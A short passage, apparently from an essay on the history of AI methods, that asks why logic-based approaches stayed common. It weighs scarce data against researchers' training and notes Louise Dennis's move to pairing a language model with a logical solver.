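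None of this could justify using logic, but it may partly explain why logic is so common. If the main cause was scarce data, logicians should have turned to machine learning after about 2018. If it was researchers' training, logicians should have kept using logic while newcomers brought in other methods. Both seem to have happened. After her work on the aircraft, Louise Dennis moved on to pairing a language model with a logical solver, while chatbot developers brought in other methods.
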